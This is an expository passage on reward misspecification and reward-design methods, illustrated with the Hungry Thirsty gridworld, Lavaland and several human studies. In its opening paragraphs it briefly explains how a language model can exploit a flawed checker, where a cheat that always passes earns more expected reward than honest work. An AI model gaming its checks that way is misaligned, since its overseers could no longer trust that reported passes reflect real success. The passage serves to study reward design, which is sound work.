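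The shortcut in Hungry Thirsty, drinking, is a legitimate part of the task that P23's reward function overvalues, whereas a language model's shortcut often exploits a flaw in the checker. A checker that gives 1 for any pass rewards cheating and honest success equally. But if a model can solve a hard problem only half the time, a cheat that always passes doubles its expected reward.

The incentive to cheat shrinks as the model gets better at the task, if the checker accepts correct work and cheating doesn't earn a bonus. The kernel reward could give such a bonus. Greater skill doesn't help in Hungry Thirsty, because even a perfect agent needs just as many steps to reach the food.

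Changing the size of the reward doesn't help with a flawed checker either, so the developer has to find and fix the flaw. A smaller thirst bonus extends the distance over which P23's reward works. But if a checker gives 100 for a pass instead of 1, the normalised advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change.

The point where failure begins is also much harder to predict for a language model. In Hungry Thirsty, a designer can calculate the break-even distance before training an agent, because the rules describe both routes. The equivalent calculation for a language model would require knowing how much effort a shortcut takes and how often it succeeds, but the developer usually hasn't discovered the shortcut yet.

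## Tests of methods for making rewards hold in new environments

Designers can rarely calculate in advance where a reward will stop working, so researchers have proposed other ways to make rewards more reliable outside the environments where designers tested them. The main question about each method is whether someone must already be able to name the harder environment, simulate it, or at least recognise it when it appears. A method that requires this can still save a lot of work, but offers little protection against an environment nobody thought of.

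### The written reward as evidence

Designers write a reward with particular environments in mind and stop adjusting it once it works there, so its exact numbers may mean very little in other environments. The method in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence about the one the designer intended.

The first step is a model of the designer. Let $\tilde{M}$ be the environment in which the designer tested the reward, $\tilde{w}$ the weights the designer wrote, and $w^*$ the weights that would express what the designer wants. An agent that follows $\tilde{w}$ in $\tilde{M}$ produces a trajectory $\xi$, and $\phi(\xi)$ lists its features, such as the number of steps on grass. The model assumes that designers are more likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the test environment:

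$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

The number $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards that produce good behaviour in $\tilde{M}$. When $\beta$ is zero, the designer writes rewards at random, and when it is large, the designer almost always writes one that produces the best possible behaviour there.

The second step is to apply Bayes' rule, which turns the model round and gives a probability for each possible intended reward:

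$$P(w^* \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M})\,P(w^*)$$

This posterior gives equal weight to any two intended rewards that were equally likely beforehand and would lead to the same behaviour in $\tilde{M}$. In the third step, the agent plans in the new environment using the whole posterior instead of the written reward.

The second step takes a lot of computation. To turn the exponential into a probability, the program has to divide by a total over every reward the designer might have written, and each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the total with a sample of rewards. In their alternative method, the agent computes the behaviour that the written reward leads to in $\tilde{M}$, treats it as an expert's demonstration, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

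### Which bonus did the designer mean?

In the water-and-food task, a successful test can reveal little. Suppose the intended reward has the form $[0, B, 1, 1]$, every $B$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the test, and the designer never makes a mistake in the test environment. The designer tests a bonus of 0.6 with the food three steps from the water, sees the agent commute and eat, and stops testing.

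Setting the earlier formula for $G(L)$ to zero gives the largest bonus for which commuting beats staying at the water:

$$B_{\max}(L) = \frac{110 \times 0.9^L}{100 - 0.9^L}$$

The threshold for the bonus is about 0.81 at three steps and 0.43 at nine. Every bonus below 0.81 produces the same behaviour in the designer's test, so the posterior is flat from 0 to 0.81 and zero above that. The posterior would be the same if the designer had written a bonus of 0.1, or the sparse reward with no bonus.

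At nine steps, commuting is better under about 53 per cent of the range of plausible rewards, and staying is better under the other 47 per cent. An agent that takes the written 0.6 literally stays at the water and cannot tell from its reward that this might be a mistake. An agent with the posterior can at least detect that the test did not determine which choice is better.

If the agent plans with the average of the posterior, a bonus of 0.40, it commutes at nine steps and stays at ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning this way ignores the uncertainty, so their agent instead chooses the plan that does best under the worst plausible reward.

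Which reward looks worst depends on what the agent compares each reward with. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change which plan is best under that reward, but it can change which reward looks worst. The next table shows three comparisons for the nine-step layout. The figures are undiscounted rewards per step, calculated for this example.

| Subtracted from each plausible reward | Worst case for commuting | Worst case for staying | Plan chosen |
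|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.23 | 0 | Commute |
| What staying at the water would earn | −0.20 | 0 | Stay |
| What commuting earned in the three-step test | −0.31 | −0.53 | Commute |

The second comparison makes the agent cautious about leaving the water, because staying always scores zero and commuting might score less. The third makes it prefer whatever most resembles its behaviour in the test. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried similar options and got the best results by comparing with the features from training, but they expected the right choice to depend on the situation. A designer who has never seen the nine-step layout has no obvious way to choose between these comparisons.

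### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland, where a robot should reach a target quickly and avoid grass and lava. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, with no lava. The test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. A program acted as the designer and wrote a reward that did not account for lava.

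The experiment had four versions. In the simplest, the robot had a sensor for lava, but since lava never appeared in training, any weight on that sensor would have produced the same behaviour there. In the second, two sensors gave matching readings for the terrain in training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. A reward that relied on the first sensor would draw the robot into the lava.

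The other two versions were more realistic, because the robot had no lava sensor and had to work from 50 raw measurements of each square. In one, the designer fitted a reward directly to measurements of dirt, grass and targets. In the other, the designer first trained a classifier to recognise those three terrains and then gave each a reward.

The robot that used the posterior and planned for the worst case ran into lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. Both did worse with the classifier, which had to label every square as dirt, grass or target, so on most maps it had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava square as the target.

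The experiment measured only the share of runs that touched lava. A robot that never moved would have got a perfect score, so the results can't show how much useful work the caution prevented. Only 5 per cent of the terrain was lava, so the robot could usually go around it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as bad ones. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will matter more than caution alone.

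The method's main attraction is that nobody had to name lava in advance. But the robot's measurements had to distinguish lava from the other terrains, and one of the candidate rewards had to be close to the intended reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its colour values. Their candidate rewards are weighted sums of features, and probably no weighted sum of red, green and blue expresses what the designer wants.

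Unlike lava, a larger grid introduces no individual state that looks unfamiliar. The agent is either hungry or fed, and either thirsty or not, whether the trip takes three steps or nine. The posterior still helps because the plausible bonuses give different total rewards for the trip, but a robot that only avoided unfamiliar squares would not detect the problem.

### Asking the designer to compare rewards

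In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) add follow-up questions for the designer. A program presents a small set of reward functions, and the designer picks the best one. The program selects the set for which the designer's answer should, on average, most reduce uncertainty about the intended reward.

These questions can reveal preferences that the best behaviour in training doesn't. In the paper's example, a designer wants an agent to book flights. The best flight on the training list is a direct daytime one, so the agent books it whether or not the reward penalises overnight flights. The program then asks the designer to choose between two rewards that would lead the agent to book worse flights. With the first, the agent would book an overnight flight for $6, and with the second, a daytime flight for $8. If the designer prefers the second reward, the program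 learns that avoiding a night flight is worth more than $2 to the designer.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this in a flight-booking task with 100 flights and in a 10 × 10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. After each of 20 questions, they planned with the average of the plausible rewards in 100 new environments and measured regret. Small random questions gave lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and well-chosen questions lowered it further. Planning took little compute because the program computed the behaviour for a pool of rewards beforehand, and even the slowest kind of question took a few seconds on one graphics chip.

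The designers were simulated and made errors at exactly the rate the program assumed, which makes the test easier than it would be with people. The method failed when the intended reward included interactions between features but the program considered only weighted sums of them. The program's uncertainty became low while its regret in the new environments was still high, so its uncertainty would not have revealed the problem.

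The training environment also limits what the questions can reveal. Mindermann and colleagues note that if a feature such as lava never appears in training, no answer can reveal its weight. Hungry Thirsty has the same limitation. In the three-step layout, rewards of the form $[0, B, 1, 1]$ lead only to commuting or staying, and a designer whose intended bonus is below 0.81 always prefers commuting. More questions about that layout wouldn't narrow the range, so someone has to provide a layout where the food is farther away.

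### A separate reward for each environment

Designers often find that changing a reward to fix behavior in one environment breaks it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* lets them write a separate reward for each environment, then combines these rewards using the same model of the designer. Each reward narrows the set of plausible intended rewards, and the robot plans with the average of those that remain.

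Two studies with people recruited online compared writing a separate reward for each environment with the usual method of writing a single reward that has to work in all of them. Each participant used both methods. The first study had 30 participants and used five grid worlds. The second had 60 participants and used a simulated robot arm that had to keep clear of a person and a vase. Averaged over both studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4 per cent less time and led to 69.8 per cent less regret in test environments that the participants had not seen.

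Part of this improvement might have come from the inference and not from splitting up the task, so the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the single reward. This lowered its regret, but separate rewards still did better.

In follow-up grid-world experiments, the method's advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. The advantage largely disappeared with only two types, because the choice was easy either way, and with all five, because the designer had to balance all of them at once. The method saved a significant amount of time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

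In another of these experiments, the researchers measured how many possible rewards would produce the desired path in each environment. When many rewards did so, participants finished faster, but the rewards they wrote had higher regret in new environments. We would expect this from the water-and-food calculation. A designer has more bonuses to choose from at three steps than at nine, so success at three steps is easier and less informative.

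If the designer of the 0.6 bonus also had to write a reward for the nine-step layout, the two rewards together would limit the intended bonus to between 0 and 0.43. At 16 steps, bonuses above 0.20 give the wrong behaviour, and these still make up more than half of that range. So writing a separate reward for each environment helps mainly at distances up to the longest one the designer included.

The researchers also showed the participants the desired path in each environment, whereas designers usually have to work out for themselves what good behaviour would look like.

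### Searching for environments where the reward misleads

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses a program to choose the environments in which a designer revises a reward. The designer writes a first reward, and the program works out which intended rewards remain plausible. It then searches for the environment that would give it the most information about which of them is right. The designer revises the reward in that environment, and the cycle repeats.

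In Hungry Thirsty, the method would choose a nine-step layout over a 16-step one. After the successful test at three steps, another three-step layout would provide no information. A nine-step layout would provide almost one bit, because the plausible rewards are split nearly evenly on whether they favour staying there. A 16-step layout would provide only about 0.82 bits, because three quarters of them favour staying.

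He and Dragan found something similar in a simulated driving task, in which a car must merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. They compared their search with choosing environments at random and with choosing the hardest ones, meaning those with the most obstacles close to the car. With simulated designers, their search led to lower regret in held-out environments than either alternative. Some of the environments it chose looked easy, such as a road with only two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

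They then ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution. There was no known correct reward, so they counted violations such as collisions, leaving the road and stopping. Rewards that experts designed with the search's help caused the fewest violations on average. In some of the environments that experts rated as the worst failures, the car committed no violations. In several of these, it narrowly avoided a collision, which a test that only counts crashes would miss. An expert watching the car could recognise the behaviour as bad without having thought of the situation beforehand.

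The designer doesn't have to name the harder environment, but someone has to build a simulator that can produce it. According to He and Dragan, their method works best when the environments available during development cover everything the robot will meet later, and a drastic difference exposes the robot to failures nobody anticipated. If the simulator generated only three-step layouts, the search would find no failures.

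The search also takes a lot of computation. In every round, the program has to solve a planning problem for each plausible reward in each candidate environment, so 1,000 rewards and 100 environments would require 100,000 plans. He and Dragan could solve their planning problems in large batches because their car's motion and rewards were simple smooth functions. They describe combining the method efficiently with reinforcement learning as an open problem.

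### Choosing where an expert demonstrates

When an expert demonstrates the task instead of writing a reward, a program can likewise choose where. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pick the environment in which the program's best plan would probably lose the most compared with an expert who knew the true reward:

$$\max_{T}\,\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big]$$

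Here $T$ is an environment, $\pi$ is a policy and $R$ is a plausible reward. $V^*_{R,T}$ is the best possible return, and $V^{\pi}_{R,T}$ is the return that the policy gets. Unlike a search for information, this criterion ignores uncertainty that would never affect behaviour. It also tends to avoid impossible environments, because a policy's return can't fall far below the best possible return where even the expert fails.

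In a maze with three goals and several strips of lava, an expert who always starts in the same layout walks to the nearest goal, so repeating the demonstration never reveals the other two. The program moved obstacles between rounds and located all three goals and every strip of lava in three rounds. Placing obstacles at random worked less well and sometimes blocked the expert completely.

A second set of experiments used a larger maze and three simulated robots. For each task, the researchers made 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing by adding walls or changing gravity and the robot's body. All methods received 50 demonstrations. The table shows the average return in the test environments, scaled so that 100 matches the expert and 0 matches a random policy.

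| Task | Reward learned in chosen environments | Reward learned in random environments | Reward learned in one environment | Copying the expert's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Deliberately choosing the environments raised the average from 37 to 57, while choosing them at random raised it to 51, so most of the gain came from having several environments. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, random choice did slightly better than deliberate choice, though the differences are within the margin of error. On Swimmer, copying the expert did far better than any learned reward, because changes in gravity and body shape hardly affected the right way to swim.

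The test environments were new, but they varied in the same ways as the environments used for demonstrations. The method needs simulators of the candidate environments and an expert who can demonstrate the task in them, and the number of policies it has to train grows with the square of the number of rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues also found the underlying reward learning unstable.

### Ranking behaviour instead of training agents

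*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) tests a reward without training an agent or solving for the reward's best policy. Someone who knows the task ranks a set of trajectories, and the same trajectories are ranked by the return each one gets from the reward. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree. It uses the same rank correlation as Booth and colleagues' comparison of rewards, so 1 means complete agreement. Potential-based shaping does not change the score if the trajectories start in the same state and the task never ends.

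This kind of check can expose a distance-related fault even on a small grid. With the earlier bonus of 0.6 and the food three steps from the water, the check can include an agent that takes a nine-step route each way. The reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so this agent earns as much per step as one whose food is nine steps from the water.

| Behaviour in the three-step layout | Share of steps fed | Reward per step |
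|---|---|---|
| Commutes directly | 53% | 0.68 |
| Commutes by the nine-step route | 23% | 0.45 |
| Stays at the water | 0% | 0.55 |

Someone who cares about eating would rank the three in the order shown. The reward ranks staying above the slow commuter, so one of the three pairs is reversed and the coefficient is 0.33. Without the slow commuter, the coefficient is 1 and the reward looks perfect. A designer can therefore find this fault without a larger grid, but must think to include an agent that takes too long.

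Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking different kinds of trajectories, and took their own from partly trained agents. They then asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The better reward in each pair was the one that produced agents that ate more. Participants chose correctly 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient, and 95 per cent when they saw the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. Participants also found the work less demanding with this extra information, though the comparison leaves out the time needed to rank the trajectories.

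All 12 trajectories in the study came from a single layout with the food three steps from the water. Scores based on 12 trajectories agreed well with scores based on 1,200 from the same layout, with an average correlation of 0.83. This supports using a small sample for that layout, but it is not evidence that a small sample would be enough with the food and water in opposite corners or on a larger grid.

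The study also didn't distinguish invalid rewards from ones that are hard to learn from. One pair was $[0, 0, 10, 10]$ and $[-0.05, 0.2, 1, 1]$. Trained agents were fed for about 50 steps per episode with the first reward and fewer than 2 with the second. If the numbers are in the usual order, the second reward works up to 14 steps by the earlier formula, so it should be valid everywhere on the study's 4 × 4 grid. The participants who rejected it were probably avoiding a learning failure.

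A reward with a high coefficient can also still make a dangerous mistake, because every pair counts equally. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a reward gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A drive with a one in ten chance of crashing is then worth 4 on average, so the reward wrongly ranks it above staying parked. This is the only mistake among six comparisons, and the coefficient is 0.67. With 12 trajectories there are 66 pairs, and a reward that got only one wrong would score 0.97.

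*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* also studied people writing rewards rather than choosing them. Eleven practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. The preferences came from one of the researchers, who had judged pairs of video clips. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time for the six people who had seen the coefficient, and 20 per cent of the time for the five who hadn't. The paper reports that the difference is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the standard errors are 18 and 20 percentage points. The agents were tested in the same kind of environment as the clips showed, so the study didn't test whether the rewards would hold in a harder one.

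Even with the coefficient, participants changed their weights 44 times on average. The researchers therefore developed a version that a program can maximise directly, so that it learns the reward from the preferences. For a pair of trajectories with returns $G_1$ and $G_2$, it averages

$$y\,\tanh\big(\alpha(G_1 - G_2)\big)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the score responds to a difference. Because the function levels off, one mislabelled pair can't dominate the result. In Lunar Lander and two simulated robot tasks, rewards learned this way did at least as well as those learned with the standard method. But preferences between clips constrain the reward only for what the clips contain, and a clip of a slow commuter has to come from somewhere.

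### Automated reward search

Programs can also search for a reward by trying many candidates, as Singh and colleagues did in the Hungry Thirsty environment. Newer tools use language models to help design the reward. According to *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, most reward-design tools, including those based on language models, require reinforcement learning runs that take too long for interactive use.

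An automated search for the reward with the best task score can overfit for the same reason that the designers in Booth and colleagues' study did when they chose rewards by hand. If the food is three steps from the water in every run, any bonus below 0.81 allows a perfect score, but 47 per cent of that range fails when the distance is nine steps. Choosing among tied rewards by learning speed could favour the larger bonuses, which are the ones that fail, because they may help an untrained agent learn to drink.

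A program can do more runs than a person who has an hour, which helps if the hard layouts are fairly common. On the 4 × 4 grid, a third of layouts put the food and water in opposite corners, so ten random layouts would miss all of these less than 2 per cent of the time. But if only one layout in a thousand were hard, ten runs would miss the hard layouts 99 per cent of the time, and the search would then select a reward without regard to whether it works in them.

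Testing the winning reward in new layouts from the same generator would show whether it won only because of the layouts the search happened to sample, but not how well it works on a grid larger than any the generator can produce. To test that, someone has to build the larger grid, keep it out of the search, and have a task metric that the program can compute there.
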